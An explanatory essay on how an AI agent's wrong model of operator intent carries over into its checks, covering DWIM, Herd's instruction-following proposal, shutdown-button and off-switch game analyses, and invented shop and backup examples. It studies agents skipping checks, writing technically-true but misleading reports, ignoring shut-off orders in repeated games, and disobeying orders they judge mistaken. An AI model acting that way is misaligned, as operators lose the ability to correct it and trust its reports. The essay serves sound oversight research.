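# When an AI agent's idea of human intent is wrong, and what that does to its checks on its own actions

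## Acting on intent, and checking

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as editing files, sending messages, running code or placing orders. Its operator is the person or group whose instructions it should follow. No operator can watch every step, so the outcome depends heavily on how the agent interprets its instructions and whether it tests that interpretation before doing something harmful. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what people want from them, propose building agents that act on what the operator means and check when it matters. But if an agent uses its own idea of what the operator means to decide what to check, an error in that idea can disable the check that should have caught it.

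Suppose a manager tells an agent to clear the old drafts out of a shared folder. Her words cover any file that someone could call an old draft. What she means is narrower. She wants the superseded versions of last year's report gone, and she would be appalled to lose the draft contract that the lawyers still need, though it would never occur to her to mention it. Her intent is what she means by the instruction, including limits she leaves unstated. (People disagree about which reading of "means" should count, the wish of the moment or the considered one. For clearing out a folder the difference seldom matters.)

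The agent has no direct access to the operator's intent. It works from an intent model, its own representation of what the operator means. In some designs, this is an explicit set of probabilities over possible goals. In an agent built on a large language model, it may be nothing more definite than what the network has learned about how people use words. If the intent model amounts to "any file with 'draft' in its name that nobody has opened for six months", the agent deletes the contract. The gap between the intent model and the actual intent is called a divergence. It can exist from the start or develop as the agent's interpretation drifts over a long task. An agent that follows instructions literally might also delete the contract, but an agent with the wrong intent model deletes it while trying to do what the manager wanted.

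A check is any step that tests an action against intent, before or during the action. The simplest check is to ask the manager and wait for an answer. The agent can also review its plan by listing the files and going through the list, or by passing the list to a person or a second program. It can predict consequences by working out who would lose what and whether a backup exists. And it can stop partway, on command or because something looks wrong, which limits the damage but doesn't undo what has already happened. Each of these takes time, and an agent that asked about every file would save the manager no work. So every check needs a trigger, a condition under which the agent carries it out, such as "ask before deleting anything without a backup" or "ask when less than 95% sure".

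### Teitelman's DWIM

Programmers met a small version of the problem more than fifty years ago. Warren Teitelman built programming tools for Lisp, the language of much early AI research, at Bolt, Beranek and Newman and later at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). In *History of Interlisp* (2008), he recalled working one night at a teletype whose sticking keys doubled his characters and filled his session with errors. He realised that any competent Lisp programmer looking over his shoulder would have understood what he was typing without knowing what the program was for. In 1970 he added a facility to the firm's Lisp system to infer what a user meant in the same way, and called it DWIM, for "do what I mean".

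The Lisp interpreter normally halted with an error when it encountered an undefined function or a variable without a value. With DWIM switched on, it called a correction routine instead. The routine searched a list of words that suited the context and computed how much each one differed from what the user had typed, allowing for common touch-typing errors such as doubled or transposed letters. If the best match was close enough, DWIM made the correction, printed a message and carried on. If not, it displayed the match and waited for approval. If nobody answered, it eventually accepted or rejected the correction itself, depending on how close the match was. Teitelman wrote that users would start a computation, go for coffee, and come back to find it finished with several corrections made.

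DWIM therefore had a crude model of intent, made of word lists and a measure of distance. According to the chapter *DWIM* in the 1983 manual for Interlisp (the system's later name), the lists favoured functions that the user called often, and DWIM also drew on the mistakes the user had been making. It also had checks with triggers. In "cautious" mode, in which the system started, DWIM proposed its corrections and waited for the user to decide. In "trusting" mode it made most of them without asking. But when the user typed an expression for immediate execution, DWIM generally behaved as if in trusting mode, whatever the setting.

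These triggers depended on the kind of error, where it occurred and how close the match was. With few exceptions, they did not depend on what the corrected command would do. In one exception, before running part of an expression a second time, DWIM checked its functions against a list of those safe to repeat, and asked the user if any were missing from the list.

The developers justified checking so lightly by arguing that a wrong correction did no harm. An error had already occurred, so the user would have had to step in anyway, and could interrupt the computation, undo the change and make the right one. In a footnote, they allowed for one exception, in which a mistaken correction might start something destructive and information might be lost before the user could react, though they wrote, "We have not yet had such an incident occur."

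The *DWIM* entry in the Jargon File, a long-running glossary of programmers' slang, describes such an incident. It says Teitelman also added a DWIM feature to the command interpreter at Xerox PARC, the program in which people typed commands to manage their files. The text editor there marked backup files with a dollar sign at the end of the name. A colleague who wanted to free some disk space typed `delete *$`, meaning every backup file, but there were none. The interpreter reported that it had found no match and was assuming he meant `delete *`, then started to delete everything on the disk. He stopped it after losing about half a dozen files.

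The disk held no backup files, so the correct response to the colleague's command was to do nothing. The program treated the empty result as a typo. The two commands differ by a single character, so a rule based on spelling, like the one in the Lisp facility, would have rated the correction safe, even though the original command affected no files and the corrected one affected all of them. The interpreter announced its assumption but didn't wait for a reply, so the colleague's only check was to stop it.

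The story is an anecdote, and although something like it probably happened, the details are too uncertain to rely on. The entry doesn't give a date or name the victim, and it ends with a joke about tying Teitelman to his chair and typing the command twice. The DWIM entry in an older edition of the Jargon File doesn't include the story and has only the remark that "anything can happen" when the facility fails. According to the Jargon File's *Revision History*, Eric Raymond made massive additions in June 1990, after a gap of seven years, so the story may have been added then or later, well after the event. Teitelman's own history leaves it out. The footnote in the manual doesn't refute it, because the manual covers the Lisp facility and the story concerns the command interpreter.

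The sources also differ on how well DWIM guessed what users in general meant. According to the Jargon File, Teitelman had fitted it to his own typing errors, and it often mishandled other people's. The manual's developers, who had reason to favor it, reported that experience with many users showed almost no mistaken corrections. Neither source gives a count.

### Do what I mean and check

Between 2023 and 2025, the alignment researcher Seth Herd reused the old name for a far more ambitious purpose. He proposed "do what I mean and check", or DWIMAC, as the central goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. His main statement of the idea is *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*.

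A DWIMAC agent has one basic motive, to follow its operator's instructions as the operator meant them, including instructions still to come. It learns what people tend to mean by what they say, whereas a value learning system tries to learn what people want and then pursue it. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Herd does not want the agent to have even a general wish to be helpful, because the agent would then decide what counts as help.

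Herd uses a good employee as his model. When she is first asked to prepare a report, she repeats back which report it is, where the data will come from and when it will be ready. When told to raise sales of one product, she avoids a strategy that would reduce sales of another, because her boss might not want that. Even if she is quite certain that he badly wants a holiday, she asks before clearing his calendar for a month. If the job is to set up a European division, she shows him possible plans before committing the budget, since each plan rules out different options. She also doesn't switch off her phone to stop him from interrupting. Herd attributes her restraint in these cases to an accurate estimate of how unsure she should be about what her boss meant.

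Herd grants that a competent agent with an uncertain goal already has some reason to ask, but he would add an explicit rule that it check whenever the consequences are large or the intent is uncertain. The PARC interpreter lacked the first condition, if the story is true. A program that could recognise "delete every file" as a large consequence would have waited for an answer, however close the spelling. Herd also wants operators to instruct the agent to tell the truth, have it run several internal reviews that predict the results of any major action, and question it about how it would interpret various commands. They would repeat all this as the agent becomes more capable.

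Herd thinks this is easier than giving an AI human values, for several reasons. Developers would not have to solve ethics first or decide what the far future should look like. They could agree on some obvious near-term improvements and leave the rest for later. The agent would also largely have the knowledge it needs already. Herd estimates that current language models understand what people mean more than 90% of the time, but he cites no measurement for that, and an agent that misread one instruction in ten could do a lot of damage quickly. He relies on diligent questioning, internal reviews and, where necessary, re-engineering to deal with the remaining errors.

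Another advantage is that an agent that follows instructions will also stop when told to, which gives it much of what alignment researchers call corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction from its operator and to assist with it. Herd distinguishes Eliezer Yudkowsky's original sense of the term, which centres on shutting down when told to, from Paul Christiano's broader and looser sense, in which the agent also helps its operator stay informed and in control.

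Herd also expects operators and the agent to correct the agent's errors together as they go, which requires enough time. He assumes that AI will take months or years to get from near-human to superhuman ability, and he concedes that the scheme might be unworkable if the rise is much faster. An agent that took its first understanding of "follow instructions" to an extreme might kill its operator after the first command so that nothing could interrupt the work. Operators would have to find and fix such readings while the agent was still too weak to act on them. Herd does not recommend building such a system, and he thinks a pause in AGI development would probably be wiser. But he claims that DWIMAC is better than an attempt at value alignment, and that developers will probably try something like it whether or not it is wise.

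By mid-2025 he was less confident. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, he judges the approach harder than he had thought, though still probably easier than full value alignment. He also thinks it is even more likely to be tried. His intuition now is that even one failure in a thousand to follow instructions is far too many, although an agent with built-in reviews might tolerate more.

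Developers train current models to fulfil the latest instruction, and a capable agent set on finishing its current task has a reason to resist anyone who would stop it or change the task. Herd proposes a ranked list of standing orders: shut down if told to, then stay open to new instructions, and only then pursue the task. He admits that this feels like a clumsy hack. It is also unclear who counts as the operator when several people disagree or when an impostor gives the orders. Users can already talk language models out of their restrictions ("jailbreaking"), and training a model to be more obedient might make it more obedient to the wrong people. Even if models obeyed perfectly, many people, some of them foolish or malicious, would command very powerful systems.

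Mixed training creates the difficulty that most directly affects an agent's model of human intent. Developers train models to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems, all at once. If such a system has a lasting memory, it can reason about how to interpret its goals and save its conclusions, which in effect changes those goals. An agent that understood its operator's intent correctly in its first week might interpret it differently after a year of keeping its own notes.

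Herd would prefer Max Harms's proposal to make corrigibility the sole target, but he doubts that alignment researchers will have the choice. He therefore still regards instruction-following, with checking as part of it, as perhaps the best realistic bet. He writes that having an AGI predict the outcome of a major request before carrying it out would not be foolproof, but would be useful in proportion to the system's skill at prediction. That seems right about predicting events, but the agent has to go back to its model of the operator's intent to judge whether the operator would object to them.

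## How a wrong idea of intent carries over into the checks

Herd met this objection in a January 2024 discussion about shutdown buttons. In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2024) sketched an agent that would obey such a button without trying to influence whether anyone pressed it. Herd commented that people would want a do-what-I-mean-and-check agent instead, and that it would shut down when told to.

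Another participant doubted that a rough knowledge of what people mean would be enough. A later comment extended this doubt from the agent's actions to its checks on them. If the agent misunderstands what we mean, "the agent's method of checking will diverge from our intended methods of checking." The two-sentence comment doesn't explain how the misunderstanding carries over into the checks, which an invented example shows more clearly.

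### Trigger, question and answer

An online shop rents its servers and storage from a cloud provider. The operations manager tells an agent to cut the monthly bill and to "ask before anything irreversible". The agent takes "irreversible" to mean "cannot be restored", which is roughly its dictionary meaning. The manager means anything the shop's customers would notice. She has used the word this way since last winter, when the checkout page ran slowly for an afternoon and some of the people who gave up never came back.

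An agent is supposed to ask before making changes that are hard to undo. On Friday evening, it considers halving the number of servers behind the checkout page. Anyone could restore them in ten minutes, so the agent goes ahead without asking. On Saturday, customers wait for the page to load, and some of them leave. The agent followed the rule as it understood it, but its wrong idea of human intent had shaped its understanding of when to ask.

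Next the agent plans to move the product catalogue to cheaper, slower storage. The move would destroy fourteen old backups, so this time the agent asks whether it may permanently delete them, saving $900 a month. She says yes, as almost anyone would. The agent doesn't mention that a product search will take four seconds instead of half a second after the move, because it included only facts about whether things can be restored. She has approved only the loss of the backups, but the agent records that she approved the whole move.

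Suppose she had written, "Yes, but be careful with anything the live site depends on." She means that the agent shouldn't slow the site down, but the agent thinks she wants to be sure that everything can be restored, so it takes a fresh copy of the catalogue and then moves it. Even if she refuses and writes, "No, leave the checkout servers alone," the agent has to work out why she refused in order to know what else the refusal covers. If it concludes that she is worried about losing payment records, it will protect the records but still halve the number of servers behind the delivery page.

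An agent that asked before every action would close off the first route and leave the other two open.

A stop command leaves less to interpret, which makes it look safer, but *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* shows that it still leaves something to interpret. The proposed agent has two parts. One pursues the useful goal and acts as though nobody will press the button, and the other pursues shutdown and acts as though somebody will. Either part can veto any action, and the agent then takes a default action instead. Because each part treats the other's case as impossible, each agrees to give the other full control in that case. When the state of the button becomes known, the part that was right takes over.

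This arrangement needs some notion of "pressed" to settle the bet. The unsolved problems johnswentworth lists include making that notion match the operator's and keeping the two matched as the agent learns more. In the shop, when the manager writes "stop", she may want the agent to make no further changes, or she may also want it to undo the changes it has made. An agent that freezes with half the checkout servers switched off has followed only the first reading. Still, the agent can probably judge whether she wants it to stop more reliably than it can judge most other things about what she wants, and a stop check is an improvement only to the extent that this is true.

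### Missed and needless checks

The shop's two readings of "irreversible" lead the agent to skip some checks the operator wants (missed checks) and to make others the operator doesn't want (needless checks).

| Action | Can it be restored? | Would customers notice? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off an idle test server | Yes | No | No question, correctly |
| Delete the only copy of customers' order history | No | Yes | A question, correctly |
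| Delete old logs from a retired test system | No | No | Needless check |
| Halve the checkout servers | Yes | Yes | Missed check |

A missed check is an action that the operator wants checked but the agent doesn't check, and a needless check is one that the agent makes when the operator doesn't want it. Suppose that the agent considers 1,000 actions in a month and asks the operator about 55 of them. The operator wanted to be asked about only 40 of those, so the other 15 checks were needless. The operator also wanted to be asked about 5 actions that the agent didn't raise, and these are the missed checks. The remaining 940 actions needed no question, and the agent asked none.

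By most measures this agent checks well. Its decision about whether to ask agrees with hers on 980 of 1,000 actions, and it asks about 40 of the 45 she cares about. But on the 20 actions where the two readings give different results, its decision is wrong every time. The high average comes from the 980 actions where both readings give the same result. Testing the agent on a sample of ordinary actions would therefore reveal very little about the five it should have asked about but didn't.

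Needless checks are also easier to notice than missed ones, because they arrive in the manager's inbox, while a missed check leaves no message. Of the 55 questions she receives over the month, 15 are pointless. If she asked the agent why it was checking with her about old logs, its answer would probably expose the misreading, so the needless checks are some of the best evidence she has about the missed ones. It would be an easy mistake to conclude from them that the agent is overcautious and tell it to ask less.

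In a 2018 discussion of corrigibility, a commenter called zhukeepa proposed a definition that in effect limits missed checks. An AI system is "high-impact calibrated" with respect to a person if it classifies an action as high-impact with probability at least 1 − ε, for some small ε, whenever that person would consider the action high-impact given what they value. The shop's agent correctly classifies 40 of the 45 high-impact actions, so its ε is about 0.11. The definition doesn't limit needless checks, so an agent that asked about everything would satisfy it perfectly.

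zhukeepa argued that corrigibility depends critically on this kind of calibration, and that a system can't extend it to new cases without sharing the person's own concepts. The cost of falling short varies a great deal. An AI that misjudges what matters to a programmer building a web app does limited damage, because the programmer can go back to an earlier version of the code. A new chief executive who doesn't share the founder's sense of what matters can ruin the company. zhukeepa also conceded that people's own ideas of what is high-impact are often wrong. The shop's manager may be thinking so hard about customers that she forgets the tax authority, which would very much like the shop to keep some of those old records. An agent that matched her reading exactly would then copy her omission.

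### When the action and the check share a mistake

Two safeguards are much better than one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose, using Herd's rough figure of 90% for language models' understanding, that an agent misreads one instruction in ten and a reviewer with the same error rate checks each plan. If their mistakes are independent, both misread one instruction in a hundred. If the reviewer takes its reading from the agent, both misread ten in a hundred, and the review catches none of the misreadings. It may still catch plenty of typing errors and broken commands, so it will look as if it's working.

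This is a correlated error, a mistake that an action and its check share because both rest on the same source. Most real checks fall between the two extremes. A second copy of the same model might well notice the checkout page if it were given the instruction without the first copy's notes. But the benefit depends on how much the action and its check rely on the same source, which the check's accuracy alone doesn't measure. The internal reviews that Herd proposes in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* will therefore help with misreadings only where the reviewer reads the instruction differently.

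The same thing can happen after the work is finished. *The AI agent that deleted 474 of my files was right* (2026), a post on a personal blog, argues that a report written by the process that did the work will miss whatever the process missed. The blogger believed the agent's summary but still checked it by pulling up the record of the change, counting the deletions, opening four of the files that should have survived, and comparing eight rows of a new spreadsheet with the notes they came from. The check found no errors. One case doesn't show how often summaries hide mistakes, but the reasoning holds. The shop's agent could end its month with a report that every change was reversible and no data was lost except with approval. The report would be true as the agent understood those words, but the manager would take it to mean that the customers had noticed nothing.

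*Detect Goodhart and shut down* compares this sort of problem to overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits its training data too closely and does badly on anything new. To catch this, developers hold back some data, the validation set, and test the model on it. A good score is strong evidence that the model will do well on new data, as long as nobody optimised the model to achieve that score. The post proposes a similar test for plans that exploit loopholes in how someone has specified an outcome. But validation data comes with correct answers, which an agent checking intent on its own doesn't have. If the shop's agent labels each held-back case itself, using "cannot be restored", its plans will pass however many cases it holds back.

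In the discussion of the shutdown proposal, a commenter used the same reasoning against Herd's scheme. The point of a separate shutdown mechanism is that it may still work when the rest of the alignment has failed. If developers train a model only to do what people mean, and the training fails, the model will probably ignore the shutdown command too. Herd agreed that a separate mechanism would be better in an ideal world, but doubted that one was possible for a superintelligent system. He also thought an AI might well misunderstand a complex request but still understand a simple order to shut down, which would let the operator try again with a better request. The commenter replied that one shouldn't assume a failure will be convenient.

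I think Herd is right about many ordinary misreadings. An agent that misunderstands "irreversible" probably still understands "shut down". But the manager can't give that order until she knows something is wrong, and she will only find out when customers tell her, by Saturday afternoon.

### Four failures that look the same from outside

On Saturday the manager sees only that the agent halved the checkout servers without asking. Several other faults would have produced the same result.

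If the agent had found the instruction ambiguous, it would have given some weight to both readings of "irreversible" and could have asked which one she meant. An agent with a wrong intent model is confident in its reading, so a rule to ask when uncertain doesn't lead it to ask.

An agent could understand her perfectly and still be wrong about a fact. It might know that she cares about customers but have traffic figures that wrongly show the site nearly empty at weekends. Better figures would correct that mistake, but they wouldn't help the agent that misunderstood her. That agent could have predicted every customer's waiting time to the second and still found no reason to ask.

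Deception is a third possibility. The agent might have known that she would object, and worded its question about the backups to keep her from noticing the slower searches. The misreading agent's question would be worded the same way, but that agent left out the searches because it thought they were irrelevant.

Finally, the agent might have known what she meant but had no motive to act on it. Many of the older thought experiments about AI risk describe this case, in which a machine has accurate beliefs, including about people, but pursues the wrong goal.

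Herd recommends questioning the agent, which can help to tell these apart, though he accepts that it won't work if the agent is already deceptive at its core. An honest agent that has misread the manager will reveal the misreading if she asks the right question. If she asks what it takes "irreversible" to mean, it may answer, "something we can't undo", and she will agree, thinking of the customers who never came back. She would do better to ask which of twenty planned changes it would bring to her first.

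### Would an intelligent machine notice?

In one thought experiment, programmers tell an AI to make people happy and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, argued in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would catch this mistake. It would know that the plan horrified people and that fallible engineers had written its goal. It should therefore treat the conflict between the plan and everything else it knew about happiness as a sign that something had gone wrong, and check before acting. He had argued earlier that a machine confused enough to equate happiness with a drip would be too confused about the rest of the world to become powerful.

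Rob Bensinger answered the earlier version in *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013). He granted that a superintelligent machine would understand what its makers had meant, but argued that understanding a wish wouldn't give it a motive to fulfil it. Programmers would have to build in that motive early, while they could still control the machine but it was still too limited to understand the wish well.

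Loosemore and Bensinger both describe a machine that understands people correctly, and they disagree about whether that understanding will govern what it does. The shop's agent has the motive that Bensinger thought would be so hard to install, but it misunderstands what the manager wants. Its plan matches that mistaken idea when it compares the two, so the conflict that Loosemore expected it to notice may never appear.

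An agent can misread intent in this way and still be generally competent. A false belief about electricity soon leads to failed predictions, but a false belief about what one manager means by one word can last a long time, because the servers' behaviour gives no evidence against it. Only people can correct it, and the agent has decided that it doesn't need to ask them.

Part of Loosemore's argument still holds, though. The agent knows much more about people than its definition of one word. It presumably knows that shops dislike losing sales and that managers get angry about slow checkout pages. If it compared its plan with all of that, it would have a fair chance of noticing a conflict. Whether it makes the comparison depends on how its designers built it, and the comparison will fail if the rest of its knowledge contains the same error.

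Language models have made this wider knowledge much easier to get. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that earlier writers on AI risk had expected it to be very hard to specify what people value in a form that a machine could use. Yet GPT-4 could already judge whether an outcome was good about as well as most people, and would give its judgement when asked. Barnett thought that developers now had something close to that specification, and that the pessimists had not properly taken this good news into account. He did not claim that they had predicted AI would never understand people.

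Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the pessimists in question, replied to Barnett. As Soares understood the argument, answering such questions had taken less work than he had expected, so human values must be easier to extract from human data than he had thought, and alignment must be that much easier. But Soares considered choosing something worth optimising for to be less than 20% of the problem. He thought most of the difficulty lay in getting an AI to pursue it.

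Others replied instead that they had always expected AI to follow instructions as intended while it was too weak to seize power, so good behaviour now was weak evidence about how it would behave later. The response was that this would be a fair answer only if today's models were behaving well as part of a long-term strategy, and that there was no sign that they were.

Barnett's evidence is more directly relevant to an agent that is sincerely trying to follow its operator than to that larger dispute. If models usually understand people as a sensible colleague would, divergences should be rarer than the older arguments implied. But that understanding helps only if the agent's check uses it, and a model can answer a question correctly when asked yet never consider it in the middle of a task. If someone asked the shop's agent whether the manager would mind a slow checkout page, it would very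 likely answer that she would. The question didn't come up during the task because the agent's trigger depended on whether the servers could be restored.

### Trying to do what someone wants

The shop's agent is trying to do what its manager wants but is wrong about what that is. Paul Christiano's definition of alignment distinguishes trying to do what someone wants from knowing what they want. In the 2018 discussion where zhukeepa proposed the definition of calibration, Christiano told the researcher Wei Dai that by "AI alignment" he meant building an AI "that is trying to do what you want it to do". An AI aligned in this sense could still make mistakes, even catastrophic ones.

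Christiano explained that he meant the phrase *de dicto* rather than *de re*, a distinction from philosophy. On the *de re* reading, "trying to do what she wants" means trying to bring about the particular things she in fact wants, such as a fast checkout page, and the agent isn't doing that. On the *de dicto* reading, it means trying to do whatever fits the description "what she wants". The agent is doing that, but it has a false belief about what fits. So it is aligned in his sense, even though it has halved the checkout servers.

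Wei Dai tested Christiano's definition of alignment with a hypothetical algorithm for inferring what a user wants. It generally works well but fails to infer that the user objects to "mindcrime", the mistreatment of conscious beings that a computer might create inside a simulation. The definition seemed to count an AI using this algorithm as aligned. Wei Dai argued that some errors must be so severe that we would no longer describe the AI as trying to do what the user wants, and that it was unclear where the line fell. Christiano replied that he had no more formal definition, that nobody else had offered a convincing one, and that there might be no sharp boundary between success and failure.

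Christiano also rejected zhukeepa's claim that corrigibility depends critically on recognising high-impact decisions. He wrote that an AI that fails to see that a decision is morally important might destroy a lot of value, because it wouldn't realise how much it could gain by finding out more first. He didn't count that as incorrigible. This usage is reasonable, and it separates two problems that need different solutions. It also means that proving an agent aligned and corrigible, in Christiano's sense, would not show that it asks when its operator would want it to.

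He expected an aligned AI to make reasonable trade-offs, not to know anyone's preferences perfectly. For instance, it should weigh the value of the information it would get by asking against the burden of asking. The shop's agent could claim to have done so. It had estimated that asking about the checkout servers would take up the manager's time on a Friday evening and give it no new information.

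## Deciding when to ask

The shop's agent was applying a standard rule from decision theory, under which an agent should ask a question if the value of the information it would bring outweighs the drawbacks of asking. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before acting. To calculate it, the agent estimates how well it will do if it acts after hearing the answer, and subtracts how well it expects to do by taking its best action now. The agent has only its own probabilities to use in these estimates.

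Suppose an operator tells an agent to clear the old backups off a storage drive. The agent considers two possibilities. She may want everything deleted, since she has just bought a new drive, or only the files more than a year old. Doing what she wants is worth 10. Deleting everything when she wanted most of it kept is worth −1,000. Deleting only the old files when she wanted an empty drive leaves the job unfinished and is worth 6. Asking her subtracts 1 for the time and annoyance, and the agent assumes that it will act correctly once she answers.

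| Action | She meant everything | She meant only the old files |
|---|---|---|
| Delete everything | 10 | −1,000 |
| Delete only the old files | 6 | 10 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 9 | 9 |

Let p be the probability that she meant only the old files. Deleting everything has an expected value of 10 − 1,010p, deleting only the old files has 6 + 4p, and asking always has 9. Asking is therefore best when p is between about 0.001 and 0.75. Above 0.75, it is better for the agent to delete only the old files and risk having to come back for the rest.

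An agent with p = 0.0005 doesn't ask. It expects 9.5 from deleting everything, and hearing the answer first would add only 0.5, less than the 1 that asking subtracts. But suppose one in twenty operators who write such an instruction means only the old files, so the agent's evidence warrants p = 0.05. Deleting everything is then worth −40.5 on average, while asking is still worth 9.

The agent followed the rule, but it used the same wrong number to judge both whether to delete and whether to ask. The error that made the deletion look safe also made the question look like a waste of time, and more careful arithmetic would give the same result.

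Under this rule, overconfidence is less likely to stop an agent from asking when the penalty for asking is smaller or the stakes are higher. Even the overconfident agent would ask if the penalty were 0.1 instead of 1, or if a wrong deletion were valued at −10,000. Herd's rule, which is to check whenever the consequences are large, ignores p. Following it would save the backups here, provided the agent knew which consequences the operator would count as large.

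Agents built on language models don't usually write down a p, and researchers have to measure how often they ask. But an operator can test whether an agent's confidence is justified by grading its readings of similar instructions. If one in twenty such instructions means "only the old files", sixty graded cases have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Showing that the rate is below the threshold of 0.001 takes roughly 3,000 graded cases with no exceptions.

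### A meaning the agent never considered

The operator has a third meaning in mind. The company retired its accounting system in the spring, and by "old backups" the operator means that system's backups, whatever their age. The drive also holds payroll records, some several years old, which the company has to keep.

This time the agent's p is 0.05, so it asks, "Everything on the drive, or only the old ones?" She replies, "Only the old ones." She is thinking of the accounting system, but the agent deletes every file more than a year old, including the payroll records.

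The agent's question couldn't reveal the third meaning, because the agent had never considered it and so had in effect given it a probability of zero. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a meaning after an answer is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by how likely that answer would be if the meaning were correct. A meaning that starts at zero therefore stays at zero, whatever the answer. Her answer only moved probability from "everything" to "more than a year old", which made the agent more certain of a wrong meaning.

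The agent valued its question at 9. Suppose the third meaning should have had a probability of 4% and losing the payroll records has a value of −500. Then asking this question and acting on the answer was actually worth about −11.

An open question, such as "Which files do you want gone?", would probably have led her to mention the accounting system, and an agent built on a language model would probably have understood the reply. But the agent has no reason to prefer the open question under the value-of-information rule. With only two meanings on its list, the open and closed questions have the same value, and the open one takes her longer to answer. The agent could reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of", but it would then have to put a value on outcomes it can't describe.

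### The off-switch game

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues have tried to make an AI's uncertainty about people the basis of its safety. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists the three principles behind the approach. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is how people behave. An assistance game turns these principles into mathematics. A human and an AI share the same payoff, but only the human knows what it depends on, so the AI has to learn from her. (An older name is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL.)

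The best-known result comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which uses a very small assistance game to study whether a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative. It can act at once, bypassing her; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it or press the switch. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

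A rational human allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. By waiting, the robot gets all the good cases and none of the bad ones. Its gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }.

Here P is a probability and E an expected value, both based on the robot's own beliefs. The gain is never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is an instance of the theorem that information has non-negative expected value, where the information is the human's decision. This result holds only if the robot believes that her decision depends on U. If the robot thought she used the switch at random, it would have no reason to leave the switch working.

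The backup agent looks much safer in this game. If it no longer has the option of deleting only the old files, and the question is free, then with p = 0.0005 the two terms are 9.995 and 0.5. The agent waits because waiting gains it 0.5. An error in p by a factor of 100 no longer does any harm, because the agent needs only to give the truth a nonzero probability and to expect a free and reliable answer.

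An agent often can't expect reliable answers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. If the backup agent believes that its operator answers wrongly one time in ten, it values waiting at about 8.9 and going ahead at 9.5, so it goes ahead even though asking carries no penalty.

The general result assumes that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U, let π′ be its slope, and let C be the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. Then

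Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

The first term is large when the robot is unsure of the action's value and her decisions track that value closely. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overrode it at random. A robot that is confident, expects its plan to be highly valuable, and doubts her judgement will therefore act without waiting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

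A robot made as uncertain as possible would be useless. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. They concluded that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

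### Repeated games and costly questions

The off-switch game is played only once, and asking carries no penalty. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, by Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave, relaxes both assumptions, along with the assumption that the human never errs.

Freedman and Gleave first let the game run for 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. The robot proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to shut off. It would comply if there were only one round, but with 99 rounds left it does better by ignoring the order and proposing the other action. They could repair this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects one plan without ending the game. The robot had misread "shut off" as a rejection of its plan partly because the human had no other way to reject it.

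A person will make more mistakes when judging longer plans, and a robot that knows this will give their answers less weight. The person could instead approve one small action at a time, but then the number of questions grows with the length of the task. A household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be very safe but of little practical use. Once the model includes a penalty for asking, the best robot sometimes acts on an uncertain guess without asking.

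Freedman and Gleave didn't find this alarming. Their robots usually paused or gathered more information after a refusal, and were unlikely to carry out the plan the human had just rejected. Gleave would prefer an assistant that asks only when it is unsure, as long as its uncertainty is calibrated. Events it gives a 5% chance should happen about 5% of the time, and the agent with p = 0.0005 doesn't meet that condition.

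Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions deference at a more basic level. An AI might not value learning at all, and even one that does might not learn people's actual preferences. The third-meaning example illustrates the second problem.

### Robots with the wrong model

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) measures what happens when a robot's model of human preferences is wrong. In the paper's game, a human gives an order at each step, and the robot decides whether to follow it. The human sometimes orders the wrong thing. Actions have features, such as cost or speed, and her preferences are the weights she gives them. The robot estimates these weights from her past orders, then takes the action that scores best on that estimate.

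If its model of the human is right, a robot that sometimes disobeys can do better than one that always obeys, because it learns to recognise the human's mistakes. An ideal robot has reason to obey every time only if the human never errs. Milli and colleagues simulated robots with the wrong list of features. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they would have with the true list, and still did better than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than if they had always obeyed.

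The shop example shows why a missing feature has this effect. Suppose the agent scores actions only by their cost and reversibility, and the manager orders it to switch the checkout servers back on. The order costs money and, as far as the agent can tell, achieves nothing. No weights on those two features would make it the best action, so the agent concludes that the order was a mistake and disobeys, trusting its own idea of what she wants over what she told it to do.

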